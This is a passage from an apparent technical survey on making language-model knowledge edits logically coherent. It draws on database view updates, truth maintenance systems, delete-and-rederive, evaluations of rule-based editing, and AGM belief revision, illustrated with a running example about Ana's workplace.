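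All three solutions are minimal, because leaving out any change either fails to put Ana in Lyon or violates a constraint. The third makes three changes and the others two, so a system that counted changes would discard it. A system that only checked whether one solution's changes were a subset of another's would keep it, with a separate version for every name the new laboratory might have. *The View-Update Problem for Indefinite Databases* replaces such versions with a single repair that uses a null value, which stands for something that exists but is unidentified. The database could then record that Ana works at some laboratory in Lyon. This removes the arbitrary choice of a name, but the system must still choose between a new job and a relocated laboratory, a choice Teniente and Urpí would leave to the user.

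Constraints can also force changes that look excessive. *A Rational and Efficient Algorithm for View Revision in Databases* (Delhibabu and Lakemeyer, 2013) keeps the rules fixed and allows only facts to change. In its example, a staff member works under whoever chairs the member's research group, and each group has one chair. When asked to place a staff member under a colleague from another group, the system replaces the chair of the staff member's group with that colleague. Delhibabu and Lakemeyer consider this too strong and prefer to record a disjunction, a statement that at least one of two facts is true.

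A repair can also satisfy every rule without being true. In another of Teniente and Urpí's examples, people have a contract if they signed an agreement and did not fail an exam. A user wants to record that Mary signed, but without giving her a contract. The minimal solution is to record that she failed the exam, although nobody has any evidence about her exam.

### A constraint solver for a model's answers

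*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to impose rules on a language model, did not change the model's parameters. It stored the model's yes-or-no answers in an external memory and used a solver to revise them. Each answer had a weight equal to the model's scaled confidence, and each constraint also had a weight. The solver searched for the assignment of true and false that minimised the total weight of overturned answers and violated constraints, a problem called weighted MaxSAT (maximum satisfiability).

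For example, the model answered that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate, but a constraint ruled out its being both. The model also believed that a pine is a tree, so rejecting "plant" would have caused more violations. The solver therefore rejected "vertebrate".

Kassner and colleagues used the question-answering model Macaw, without retraining it, and 2,612 constraints about animals and plants. Of these, 1,836 were implications, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and the rest were mutual exclusions. The test covered 85 kinds of animal and plant and 12,525 statements. They measured consistency as the share of constraints that held, counting only those whose condition the system believed, and accuracy as the F1 score on true statements.

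| System, after all questions | Accuracy (F1) | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| With solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| With solver and earlier answers in the prompt | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The rise in consistency is unsurprising, since the solver optimises it. The rise in accuracy matters more, but the test favoured the solver. Kassner and colleagues labelled some statements by hand and derived the labels of others from the same implications and exclusions that the solver enforced, so accuracy partly measured agreement with those rules.

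The solver also introduced errors. Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat. But rats have tails and catch mice, and several weak constraints of this kind together outweighed Macaw's answer, so the solver marked "a rat is a cat" as true.

In the brief experiment that came closest to an edit, a person corrected every wrong belief in the memory (about six on average) after the first tenth of the questions. By the end, accuracy and consistency were each two points higher than the corrections alone would explain, so the solver had used them to change other beliefs.

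Given the edit "Ana works in Lyon", a weighted solver would always find some repair, but its choice may not be well justified. Suppose the model is 0.9 confident that Ana works at Norte Lab and 0.6 confident that Norte Lab is in Porto, while the edit and the rules have larger weights. The solver drops the lab's location because the model is less confident in it. That repair is wrong if Ana has in fact changed jobs. The model's confidence in its old facts is some evidence about which of them was mistaken, but very little about which has since changed.

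### Adding the edits that follow from an edit

Another approach is to work out the consequences of an edit and install them as further edits. *Leveraging Logical Rules in Knowledge Editing* (Cheng, Ali and colleagues, 2024) presents a three-step version called RULE-KE.

1. Mine rules from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, with the program AMIE3, and give each rule a score between 0 and 1 for how reliable it is.
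2. Compare the relation in the edit with the relations in each rule's conditions. Keep a rule if the similarity multiplied by the rule's score exceeds 0.8.
3. Fill in the rest of the rule from other edits or, failing that, by asking a language model. Add the conclusion to the list of edits.

If an edit says that Tom has moved from Amazon to Twitter, RULE-KE uses a rule linking a company, its owner and an employee's boss to add the edit that Tom's boss is Elon Musk. Any editing method can then process the longer list of edits.

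To test this, Cheng and colleagues built RKE-EVAL, a set of 2,947 multi-hop questions based on 17 rules. They tried weight editors as well as methods that keep edits in an external memory and retrieve them when answering, such as PokeMQA and TEMPLE-MQA. These are the percentages of correct answers with a batch size of one:

| Method | Model | Original edits only | With RULE-KE |
|---|---|---|---|
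| ROME | Llama 2 7B Chat | 11.4 | 22.0 |
| MEMIT | Llama 2 7B Chat | 15.1 | 29.1 |
| PokeMQA | Llama 2 7B | 19.8 | 42.2 |
| TEMPLE-MQA | GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | 37.3 | 65.2 |

Cheng and colleagues report relative gains of up to 92% for weight editors and 112.9% for memory-based methods. In percentage points, the gains are about 14 for MEMIT and 22 for PokeMQA, and MEMIT still answered most questions wrongly. When MEMIT installed all the edits together, it scored 0.54% without the extra edits and 0.95% with them. RKE-EVAL also suits the method unusually well, because its questions come from rules mined from the same knowledge graph. On MQuAKE-CF-3K, an existing multi-hop benchmark, MEMIT rose only from 14.3% to 18.7%.

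RULE-KE performed worse when it had to reason backwards through a rule. If Norte Lab moves, the system must identify the lab's employees before it can update their cities. Cheng and colleagues traced many failures to queries like this, which have several correct answers. Their procedure fills each place in a rule with one entity, so it might change Ana's city to Lyon but leave Bruno's as Porto.

A more basic limit is that RULE-KE compares an edit only with a rule's conditions, not its conclusion. The rule for Ana's city would therefore apply to a change in her employer but not to the edit "Ana works in Lyon". In database terms, RULE-KE performs view maintenance but not view updates.

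Later systems follow a similar plan. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) uses a knowledge graph to generate additional edits and reports better answers to multi-hop questions. For *ChainEdit*, Dong, Shen and colleagues (2025) mined 3,120 candidate rules from Wikidata, including inverse relations and chains of two or three relations, and kept those that the model itself rated "true" or "usually true". They narrowed these further by hand, and the system used the remaining rules to generate related edits, which it installed in one batch with the original.

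Dong and colleagues measured logical generalization on RippleEdits, a benchmark with hand-written rules. Logical generalization is the share of correct answers about facts that follow from an edit by a rule. Adding edits for these derived facts raised MEMIT's score on Llama 3 8B Instruct from 18.6% to 58.7%. But its success on the original edits fell from 99.8% to 90.0%, because MEMIT handles several edits about one subject poorly and the derived edits often share the original's subject. A modified version, MEMIT-Merge, succeeded on 98.2% of the original edits and scored 61.5% on logical generalization.

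Knowing the linking facts was evidently not enough for the model to apply the rule. To test whether missing facts alone explained the earlier failures, Dong and colleagues removed questions that depended on facts the model did not know. MEMIT-Merge still scored only 19.5% without the derived edits, compared with 71.0% with them.

*ChainEdit* must also handle rules that allow more than one possible update. Siblings normally have the same father, so if an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either Alice gets Carol's father or Carol gets Alice's. Dong and colleagues compare these updates to two different adoptions, and cite *EVEDIT* for the point that an ordinary edit cannot determine which one took place. Their rule format can represent both updates, but a user or another system has to choose between them.

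### A benchmark built from mined rules

Rules can also supply test questions. In *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026) sampled 1,000 prompts from each of two editing datasets, MLaKE and MQuAKE. They looked up the entities in DBpedia, a knowledge graph drawn from Wikipedia, which left 831 and 961 usable prompts, respectively. They then used AMIE3 to mine rules from the DBpedia triples and a language model to turn the rules and triples into questions with answers.

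They tested three editing methods: ROME, fine-tuning with a limit on how far the weights may move, and Knowledge Neurons, which finds and alters individual neurons associated with a fact. The scores below are for MLaKE. F1 here measures word overlap between the model's answer and the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | Model | Edited facts (F1) | Entailed facts (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
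| ROME | GPT-2 medium | 16.36 | 8.67 |
| ROME | GPT-2 large | 10.23 | 6.08 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-2 large | 24.58 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-2 XL | 17.15 | 0.63 |
| Knowledge Neurons | GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 14.26 |

Moteu Ngoli and colleagues report a gap of up to 24% between edited and entailed facts. This matches the largest gap in the results, 24 points for fine-tuning on GPT-2 large, but that model gave an exact answer about the edited fact in only 7.45% of cases. On MQuAKE, neither ROME nor fine-tuning produced a single exact answer about an edited fact. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues tested only small models from the 2019 GPT-2 family and leave newer models to future work.

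The Knowledge Neurons method almost never installed the edit, yet it scored more than ten times as high on the facts that were supposed to follow from the edit. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues interpret this as good generalization. A simpler explanation is that many of the "entailed" questions do not depend on the edit. One published sample combines a rule about web pages that share a thumbnail image with the question "What is Carl Sagan's occupation?" The expected answer, "author", has no evident connection to the rule. A model could answer correctly from what it learned in training, whether or not the edit worked.

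Under the benchmark's formal definition, the correct answer is the one that a rule gives after the edit. But the procedure for writing questions uses DBpedia's existing triples, not the edited one. The tables also omit scores for unedited models, which would show how much of each result the edit caused. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how far edits spread, though the scores below 1 for fine-tuning suggest that fine-tuning badly damaged the models' other answers or never gave them usable ones.

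### Valerie Hobson's husband

The benchmark's main example concerns the actress Valerie Hobson. An edit changes her citizenship from the United Kingdom to Australia, and the test then asks for her husband's nationality. The expected answer follows from this rule:

$$\text{spouse}(X,Y) \land \text{citizenship}(X,Z) \Rightarrow \text{nationality}(Y,Z)$$

Spouses often share a citizenship, but they don't have to, so the edit does not entail that Hobson's husband is Australian. Marriage is symmetric, so if her husband is British, the rule that spouses share a citizenship implies that she is British too. This conflicts with the edit, which made her Australian. There are three ways to resolve the conflict.

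| Outcome | Further change to the facts | Does the rule still hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Her husband also becomes Australian | His nationality | Yes |
| They are no longer married | The marriage | Yes |
| The couple has two nationalities | None | No, they are an exception |

A system that strictly enforces the rule can only produce one of the first two outcomes or reject the edit. Under abduction, both repairs would be minimal, since each changes one fact about the couple. The third outcome is the most plausible, because changing one person's citizenship doesn't end the marriage or naturalise the spouse. Yet a model that still gave the husband's nationality as British would fail this benchmark, though it would pass a locality test that counted his nationality as an unrelated fact.

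The same problem affects other rule sets. Some of the 17 rules in RKE-EVAL hold by definition, such as the rule that a parent's father is a grandfather. Others are tendencies, such as the rules that people born in a country hold its nationality and that citizens of a country speak its official language as their native language. Another rule makes a father's wife the child's mother. If Ana's father remarries, this rule makes her stepmother her mother, and a rule that everyone has one mother would then delete her real mother. RULE-KE considers a rule's reliability when deciding whether to use it, but once a rule has passed the threshold, its conclusion enters the list of edits like any other fact.

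### Strict rules and defaults

A strict rule has no exceptions, so a counterexample shows that one of the facts is wrong or that the rule is false. A default supports a conclusion only while nothing defeats it. The two also differ when one reasons backwards. If spouses had to share a citizenship, an Australian woman and a British man could not be married. If the rule is only a default, their different citizenships give no reason to doubt the marriage.

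The weights in *BeliefBank* allow exceptions by penalizing violations of a constraint rather than forbidding them, but they don't identify which cases are exceptions. When the solver overrode the model's answer about rats, it had no information that rats were an unusual case.

Accepting an exception raises the further question of how far it should reach. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, illustrate this with a theory that predicts that birds fly and an observation of a penguin that doesn't. Exempting only that penguin leaves the wrong prediction in place for the next one, while exempting all birds discards many correct predictions. The useful exception covers penguins. Let $E$ be the set of predictions before the revision, $E'$ the set afterwards, and $W$ the predictions that ought to go. Cooper and colleagues' proposed test requires

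$$E \setminus E' = W,$$

so the revision must withdraw everything in $W$ and nothing else.

The released dataset uses explicit theories about genes and does not yet include this requirement. Of its 336 test tasks, 36 call for an exception, and an exception that names a single entity can pass. A simple symbolic procedure solved all 336 tasks, as did GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. This suggests that current models can make a local exception to a written rule without changing its other consequences. It does not show that a weight edit would be consistent with the facts and rules, because the models had them in the prompt.

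An exception for only Hobson and her husband would handle this edit but give the wrong answer for the next person who changed citizenship. Dropping the default rule would remove a reasonable guess about couples when nothing else is known about them. A better exception might cover everyone who acquires a new citizenship after marrying. A developer could also replace the rule with a probability, so that Hobson's new citizenship would make her husband somewhat more likely to be an Australian citizen.

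## Withdrawing beliefs whose reasons have gone

A set of beliefs can satisfy every rule and still include one that nobody has any reason to hold. Suppose a system's only reason for believing that Ana speaks Portuguese is that she works in Porto, and she then moves to Lyon. People in Lyon may speak Portuguese, so the belief breaks no rule, and a solver that only enforces rules would keep it. Under the foundations theory, a system should keep a belief only while it has a justification for it, so it should withdraw this one.

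The theory also limits which beliefs should be withdrawn. If Ana grew up in Braga, another Portuguese city, that is a separate reason to think she speaks Portuguese, and her move doesn't affect it. The belief should be withdrawn if both reasons are lost, but not if only one is.

### Doyle's truth maintenance system

The computer scientist Jon Doyle published an influential truth maintenance system in 1979. In a later paper, he explained that such programs use records of inferences to trace the consequences of initial changes. A separate program, the problem solver, draws the inferences. The truth maintenance system stores each one as a justification and works out which beliefs still have support.

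*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes Doyle's system, which gives every statement a node and marks the node "in" if the system believes the statement and "out" if it doesn't. "Out" does not mean false, since a system can lack grounds for believing that Ana speaks Portuguese without believing that she doesn't.

Each justification has an in-list and an out-list of other nodes. It is valid when everything on the in-list is in and everything on the out-list is out. A node is in when it has at least one valid justification. Ana's case needs five:

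| Belief | In-list | Out-list |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works at Norte Lab | The staff list names her | Ana has left Norte Lab |
| Norte Lab is in Porto | The directory gives a Porto address | Norte Lab has moved |
| Ana works in Porto | Ana works at Norte Lab; Norte Lab is in Porto | (empty) |
| Ana speaks Portuguese | Ana works in Porto | (empty) |
| Ana speaks Portuguese | Ana grew up in Braga | (empty) |

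The out-lists express defaults. The system accepts the staff list unless "Ana has left" is in. If that belief comes in, "Ana works at Norte Lab" goes out, and so does "Ana works in Porto", which depends on it. The system keeps one valid justification for each belief as its current support. If Ana's workplace was the current support for "Ana speaks Portuguese", the system switches to the justification based on the Braga report, and the belief stays in. If the Braga report also goes out, the belief has no valid justification left and goes out too.

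Beliefs that support each other could remain after their other reasons are gone. Suppose the problem solver infers that Ana listens to Portuguese radio because she speaks Portuguese, and also that she speaks Portuguese because she listens to the radio. With Porto and Braga both gone, each belief would still justify the other. Doyle's system rules this out by requiring well-founded support, meaning that a chain of justifications has to start outside the loop.

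### Finding the assumption behind a contradiction

According to a new report, Ana works in Lyon. Doyle's system accepts this unless the report is shown to be wrong. The problem solver marks "Ana works in two cities" as a contradiction. The system then traces the justifications back to the assumptions involved, which are beliefs whose current justification has something on its out-list. The assumptions here are that Ana works at Norte Lab, that Norte Lab is in Porto, and that Ana works in Lyon.

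The system must give up one of these assumptions. If it gives up Ana's job at Norte Lab, it adds a justification for "Ana has left Norte Lab", whose in-list contains the staff list entry and the other two assumptions. That belief comes in, the belief that she works there goes out, and the contradiction disappears. This technique, dependency-directed backtracking, avoids undoing choices unrelated to the contradiction. De Kleer illustrates the work it can save with a puzzle of three two-way choices. Trying every combination took 24 time-consuming calculations. Undoing the most recent choice after each failure took 14, eight of which were avoidable.

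But the justifications only identify which beliefs could be withdrawn. The system could just as well have recorded that the laboratory had moved or that the report was wrong, so a view update is still ambiguous even when the reasons for beliefs are stored.

### Labelling beliefs with sets of assumptions

Doyle's system maintains one consistent set of beliefs at a time, which de Kleer found inadequate for work on electronic circuits. A troubleshooting program assumed that each component worked, predicted the circuit's behaviour and compared the predictions with measurements. A contradiction showed that at least one of the components used in the prediction was faulty. To decide what to measure next, the program had to keep several incompatible explanations available at once.

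De Kleer's version attaches to each belief a label listing the sets of assumptions from which it follows. De Kleer calls such a set an environment. Let $N$ be the assumption that Ana works at Norte Lab and $B$ the assumption that she grew up in Braga, and treat the laboratory's address as certain for now. The labels are:

- Ana works in Porto: $\{\{N\}\}$
- Ana speaks Portuguese: $\{\{N\},\{B\}\}$

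Formally, a belief $n$ holds in environment $E$ if $E, J \vdash n$, where $J$ is the set of recorded justifications and $\vdash$ means "together imply". The system keeps every label consistent, sound, complete and minimal. DeCoste (1991) gives a compact statement of these conditions:

- Consistent: no environment in the label contains a known contradiction.
- Sound: the belief holds in every environment listed.
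- Complete: every consistent environment in which the belief holds contains one of those listed.
- Minimal: no listed environment contains another.

The second label omits $\{N,B\}$ because labels keep only minimal sets, and either assumption is enough alone. To check a belief, the system tests whether any set in its label is a subset of the current environment. When Ana leaves Norte Lab, the environment shrinks from $\{N,B\}$ to $\{B\}$. The set $\{B\}$ in the label still passes the test, so the belief that she speaks Portuguese still holds. If the Braga report is also withdrawn, the environment is empty and the test fails. None of this changes the label, so if Ana returned to her old job, the system would only have to put $N$ back in the environment.

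Contradictions work differently here too. Let the address be an assumption, $P$, and let $L$ be the assumption that Ana works in Lyon. The system records $\{N,P,L\}$ as a "nogood", a combination that cannot hold, but it doesn't have to choose a culprit. Three largest consistent environments remain:

| Environment | What it means | Does Ana speak Portuguese? |
|---|---|---|
| $\{N,P,B\}$ | The Lyon report is wrong | Yes |
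| $\{N,L,B\}$ | Norte Lab is not in Porto | Yes |
| $\{P,L,B\}$ | Ana has left Norte Lab | Yes |

Like the method of Fagin, Ullman and Vardi, this keeps every alternative, and it also shows which conclusions don't depend on the choice. Ana speaks Portuguese in all three cases because of Braga. Without $B$, she speaks it only in the first.

The approach can require a lot of computation, since $n$ assumptions allow up to $2^n$ environments. De Kleer recommends it for tasks that require many solutions and acknowledges that controlling it takes extra work when only one solution is needed.

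### Delete and rederive

Databases face the same problem when they store the rows of a view instead of computing them for every query. If a base fact goes, some stored rows may have lost their support and others may not. Ana's case adds two Datalog rules to the earlier one that derives the city where a person works:

```
speaks(P, Portuguese) :- works_in(P, Porto)
speaks(P, Portuguese) :- grew_up_in(P, Braga)
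```

Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian (1993) proposed an algorithm called delete-and-rederive in *Maintaining Views Incrementally*. Let $E$ be the base facts and $I$ be those facts plus everything the rules derive from them. A user removes the facts $E^-$ and adds $E^+$.

1. Overdelete. Start a set $D$ with $E^-$. Add to it every derived fact in $I$ that has at least one derivation using a member of $D$, and repeat until $D$ stops growing. Remove $D$ from $I$.
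2. Rederive. Put back each fact in $D$ that is still a base fact or that some rule derives from the facts that remain.
3. Insert. Add $E^+$, then everything that follows from the restored and new facts.

When Ana leaves Norte Lab, step 1 deletes the beliefs about her job, her city and her Portuguese. Step 2 restores the belief about her Portuguese because the Braga fact still supports it. If a user then removes the Braga fact, step 1 deletes that belief again, and step 2 doesn't restore it because no rule supports it any longer.

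The same paper presents a counting algorithm, which stores how many derivations each row has but not the derivations themselves. *Materialized Views*, by Gupta and Mumick, reprints the paper's example of a network in which point *a* reaches *c* in two hops through either *b* or *d*, but reaches *e* only through *b*. Deleting the link from *a* to *b* lowers the counts for both routes by one. The algorithm keeps the row for *a* to *c*, which still has one derivation, and removes the row for *a* to *e*, which has none.

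Here is what each method does with "Ana speaks Portuguese":

| Method | Both reasons hold | Ana leaves Norte Lab | The Braga report also goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doyle | In | In, now supported by Braga | Out |
| De Kleer | Holds in $\{N,B\}$ | Holds in $\{B\}$ | Fails in the empty environment |
| Counting | Count of 2 | Count of 1 | Count of 0, deleted |
| Delete-and-rederive | Stored | Deleted, then restored | Deleted |

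Counting fails with beliefs that support each other in a loop, such as Ana's Portuguese and her radio habits. Every trip around the loop adds another derivation, so the count has no limit. Counting only direct derivations avoids this, but then each belief keeps a count of one because of the other. Delete-and-rederive handles the loop correctly because it removes both beliefs in step 1, so neither can restore the other.

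Delete-and-rederive requires extra work. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, point out that step 2 runs rules backwards, from a conclusion to possible reasons for it. In one of their examples, deriving the facts took time proportional to the number of facts, but checking them after a deletion took time proportional to the square of that number. They reduced this work by combining delete-and-rederive with counting. Overdeletion, the step that deletes too much, can also be slow. *Incremental Maintenance of DatalogMTL Materialisations* (2025), which extends the algorithm to rules about time, found that this step usually took longest because it generated the most facts.

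### Do agents need to remember their reasons?

The philosopher Gilbert Harman made the main objection to the foundations theory in *Change in View* (1986). People seldom keep track of why they came to believe something, so they would lose much of what they know if they had to drop every belief they could no longer justify. Harman defended a coherence theory, under which people may keep a belief that fits with their other beliefs unless they have a particular reason to give it up. For example, someone who has known for years that Ana speaks Portuguese, but has forgotten how they found out, may go on believing it after hearing that she has left Porto.

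Harman did accept that people should abandon a belief if they come to think their reasons for it were bad. They can apply that exception only if they remember something of those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* gives an example, though for a different purpose. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then hears from a knowledgeable friend that the book is a historical novel. The reader should then give up both beliefs, although neither conflicts with anything else the reader believes. A reader who had forgotten that the beliefs came from the book would keep them.

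Coherence theorists wanted agents to rank beliefs by how readily to give them up, instead of tracking the reasons for them. Doyle replied in 1992 that this would not obviously be easier, because a ranking detailed enough to reflect the reasons would take at least as much work to update as the reasons themselves.

Delete-and-rederive suggests a further reply to Harman's objection. It stores base facts, rules and their consequences but no justifications, and reconstructs the reasons for a belief when they have to be checked. The objection is strong against requiring agents to remember every inference, but weaker against requiring them to be able to find out whether a belief still has support.

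### Why an editor cannot read reasons from the weights

Someone editing a language model's weights has no list of justifications to consult, and no separate base facts and rules from which to reconstruct one. Training adjusts the same weights on each batch of text to make the token that comes next in the text more probable. One document about Ana's childhood in Braga and another about her job in Porto might both make the model more likely to describe her as a Portuguese speaker. Training adds their effects together without recording what each document contributed.

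The value vectors that ROME changes don't supply the missing links between beliefs and their reasons either. Ana's vector might encode both her city and her language, but nothing in it marks one as the reason for the other. An engineer could ask the model why Ana speaks Portuguese, but the model would generate a new explanation, and its plausibility would not be evidence that the facts it cites produced the original answer.

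Editing by triples is also poorly suited to withdrawing beliefs. ROME works by making a new object more probable, so it can replace "Portuguese" with "French", but losing a reason to believe "Portuguese" is no reason to believe "French". Once both reasons have gone, the model should be uncertain whether Ana speaks Portuguese. An editor would have to express that uncertainty as a target, such as "unknown", and choose in advance every belief to which it should apply.

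### Withdrawing a reason in conversation

Researchers can at least check whether a model uses reasons correctly when those reasons are written in the prompt. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) gave ten open-weight models some evidence and a question, then withdrew part of the evidence and asked the question again. The models had between 4 and 32 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. The researchers left the original evidence and the model's first answer in the conversation, and never said that the withdrawn statement was false.

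Their simplest task, SimplePriority, lists three candidates with scores. The model should choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose B has priority and the user then withdraws it. B is still the right choice if B has the highest score, just as Braga still supports the belief that Ana speaks Portuguese. If A has the highest score, the answer should change to A.

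Park and colleagues also adapted three existing datasets. In bAbI, a person moves between rooms, and the user withdraws one report of a movement. FOLIO and ProofWriter ask whether a statement is true, false or unknown given some premises. In one ProofWriter-style example, which closely matches the Braga case, Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws "Anne is blue", it still follows that she is quiet, but if the user also withdraws "Anne is kind", whether she is quiet becomes unknown.

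These are the average accuracies, in percent. "Direct" means the model gave only an answer, and "reasoned" means it wrote a brief reason first.

| Dataset | Before withdrawal | Should stay, direct | Should stay, reasoned | Should change, direct | Should change, reasoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0 | 46.7 | 74.5 | 93.1 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 79.8 | 56.4 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.9 |
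| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 42.3 | 58.4 |

The models answered every SimplePriority question correctly at first, so misunderstanding the task cannot explain the drop to 46.7%. In some of the written reasons, the model excluded a candidate that had lost priority and compared only the other two, which may explain the drop. This mistake gives the right answer exactly when the answer should change. It resembles delete-and-rederive without the rederivation step.

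On FOLIO, whenever an answer should change, the correct new answer is "unknown". The models did better on those questions (81.3%) than on the original ones (63.1%), which suggests that many models switched to "unknown" too readily after any withdrawal. In some FOLIO cases the withdrawn premise was irrelevant to the conclusion, so changing the answer was an even clearer error. The FOLIO figures deserve some caution because Park and colleagues produced the 500 basic test cases from only 24 originals by renaming entities, shuffling premises and negating conclusions. The bias towards change is also not universal, since the models' direct answers on bAbI were worse when the answer should change.

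Models varied widely around these averages. On SimplePriority, Qwen3 14B gave the right direct answer in 17.1% of cases where the answer should have stayed the same, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did so in 91.1%. None of the ten is a current frontier model, so the results don't show how the strongest systems handle a withdrawn reason.

To test whether the earlier answer misleads the models, Park and colleagues blocked attention from the last input token to different parts of the conversation. On SimplePriority, blocking the earlier answer raised accuracy in the should-stay cases by only 0.9 percentage points, while blocking the original evidence lowered it by 12.3 points. The other datasets showed no consistent pattern, and information can reach the last token by other routes, so the experiment doesn't establish what caused the errors.

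### Instructions and fine-tuning

Telling the models to reconsider helped little. Park and colleagues tried thirteen instructions on five of the models, including one to keep the previous answer if the remaining evidence still supported it. In cases where the answer should stay the same, instructions about the remaining evidence raised direct accuracy by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to answer carefully. On SimplePriority, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 7.0 for general advice. On FOLIO, accuracy fell by 0.8 points.

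Fine-tuning helped much more on the dataset that the models were trained on than on other datasets. Low-rank adapters raised should-stay accuracy by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the dataset, and Qwen3 14B went from 17.1% to 99.8% on SimplePriority. Adapters trained on SimplePriority brought only modest average gains elsewhere: 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on bAbI. Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. The models may have learned patterns specific to each dataset more than a general habit of checking what support remains.

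The should-stay cases set this study apart. According to Park and colleagues, the earlier benchmark ReviseQA removes premises only when the answer should change, and DeltaLogic labels the answer "unknown" whenever it removes support. A model that abandoned its answer after every withdrawal could do well on such questions. *STALE* (Chao and colleagues, 2026) examines the related problem of whether agents recognise when later observations have invalidated their stored memories, and act accordingly.

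### What a test of edited weights would need

Park and colleagues tested retraction in a prompt, not changes to a model's weights. Their models could consult the remaining evidence, and the user told them exactly what to ignore, which an edited model isn't told. Errors in this easier setting give some reason to doubt that weight edits withdraw beliefs correctly, but they don't measure how well weight edits do so.

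An evaluator could test this directly by fine-tuning a model on both reasons for believing that Ana speaks Portuguese, without stating that she does, and then removing one reason by editing or by unlearning (training a model to lose particular information). The evaluator would first have to confirm that the model reaches the conclusion from either reason alone, because otherwise its answer after the removal would reveal little. If the model still held the belief after losing both reasons, the belief might rest on something else, such as Ana's Portuguese-sounding surname.

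The edited model could be compared with copies that never saw the withdrawn reason. If the engineer removes Ana's job in Porto, the model should answer like a copy trained on the fact about Braga but not the one about Porto. If the engineer removes both facts, it should answer like a copy trained on neither. Comparing probabilities would matter as much as comparing answers, because losing one reason may leave "Ana speaks Portuguese" believable but less certain.

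## Matching what a rational agent would believe

Strict rules and recorded justifications don't determine how much less certain a belief should become when it loses one of its reasons. On another view, an edit is evidence, and it is coherent if the model ends up with the beliefs that a rational agent with the model's earlier beliefs would have after receiving that evidence. Philosophers call this kind of change belief revision. Their best-known formal theory deals with beliefs that an agent either holds or doesn't, while Bayesian theories deal with degrees of belief.

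### Expansion, contraction and revision

Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published the first of these theories in 1985, and it now bears their initials, AGM. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, an agent's beliefs are a set of sentences, $K$, that contains all its own logical consequences. In symbols, $K = Cn(K)$. No real agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, so the philosopher Isaac Levi interpreted $K$ as what the agent is committed to believing. The theory has three operations:

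- Expansion, $K+p$, adds the sentence $p$ and all that follows from it, and removes nothing: $K+p = Cn(K\cup\{p\})$.
- Contraction, $K\div p$, removes sentences until the rest no longer imply $p$, and adds nothing.
- Revision, $K*p$, adds $p$ and removes whatever would contradict it.

Revision combines the other two. The agent first gives up the negation of $p$ and then adds $p$, a recipe known as the Levi identity:

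$$K*p = (K\div\neg p)+p$$

To accept "Ana works in Lyon", the agent first weakens its beliefs until they no longer imply that she doesn't. AGM has six basic postulates for revision:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | $K*p = Cn(K*p)$ | The agent accepts all consequences of its new beliefs |
| Success | $p\in K*p$ | The agent accepts the new sentence |
| Inclusion | $K*p\subseteq K+p$ | The agent adds nothing beyond what $p$ and the old beliefs imply |
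| Vacuity | If $\neg p\notin K$, then $K*p=K+p$ | If $p$ contradicts nothing, the agent gives up nothing |
| Consistency | If $p$ is consistent, so is $K*p$ | Only a contradictory input can produce contradictory beliefs |
| Extensionality | If $p\leftrightarrow q\in Cn(\varnothing)$, then $K*p=K*q$ | Logically equivalent inputs have the same result |

The usual tests of an edited model cover only part of this list. Efficacy corresponds to Success. Paraphrase prompts check a small part of Closure, which also requires the model to believe everything else that follows from the edit.

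Contraction has similar postulates, and philosophers have argued most about one called Recovery, $K\subseteq(K\div p)+p$. It requires an agent that gives up $p$ and then accepts it again to regain every belief it had before. The reader who learned about Cleopatra's son and daughter from a historical novel is a counterexample. After giving up the belief that Cleopatra had a child, the reader might learn from a reliable source that she did. Recovery would then restore both the son and the daughter, although the new source mentioned neither. The dispute resembles the one between Bancilhon and Spyratos, who required that users be able to cancel an update, and Keller, who did not.

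### Why the agent needs a ranking

The postulates allow more than one outcome. To contract $K$, the agent considers every maximal subset of $K$ that doesn't imply the unwanted sentence, much as in the method of Fagin, Ullman and Vardi. A selection function then picks the best subsets, and the agent keeps the sentences they share.

An agent with no preferences might keep only what all the subsets have in common. Because $K$ is logically closed, the agent would then lose unrelated beliefs. Suppose $K$ includes "Bruno works at Norte Lab" and implies that Ana doesn't work in Lyon. Then $K$ also includes the weaker sentence "Either Bruno doesn't work at Norte Lab or Ana doesn't work in Lyon". Some of the largest subsets contain this weaker sentence and must leave out the one about Bruno's job, because the two together imply that Ana doesn't work in Lyon. The same argument works for any other old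 belief. After the revision, the agent would believe only that Ana works in Lyon and what logically follows from that.

Gärdenfors proposed that agents rank beliefs by "epistemic entrenchment", meaning how useful they are in inquiry and deliberation, and give up the least entrenched first. If $p$ implies $q$, $p$ can't be more entrenched than $q$, because an agent who gives up $q$ must also give up $p$.

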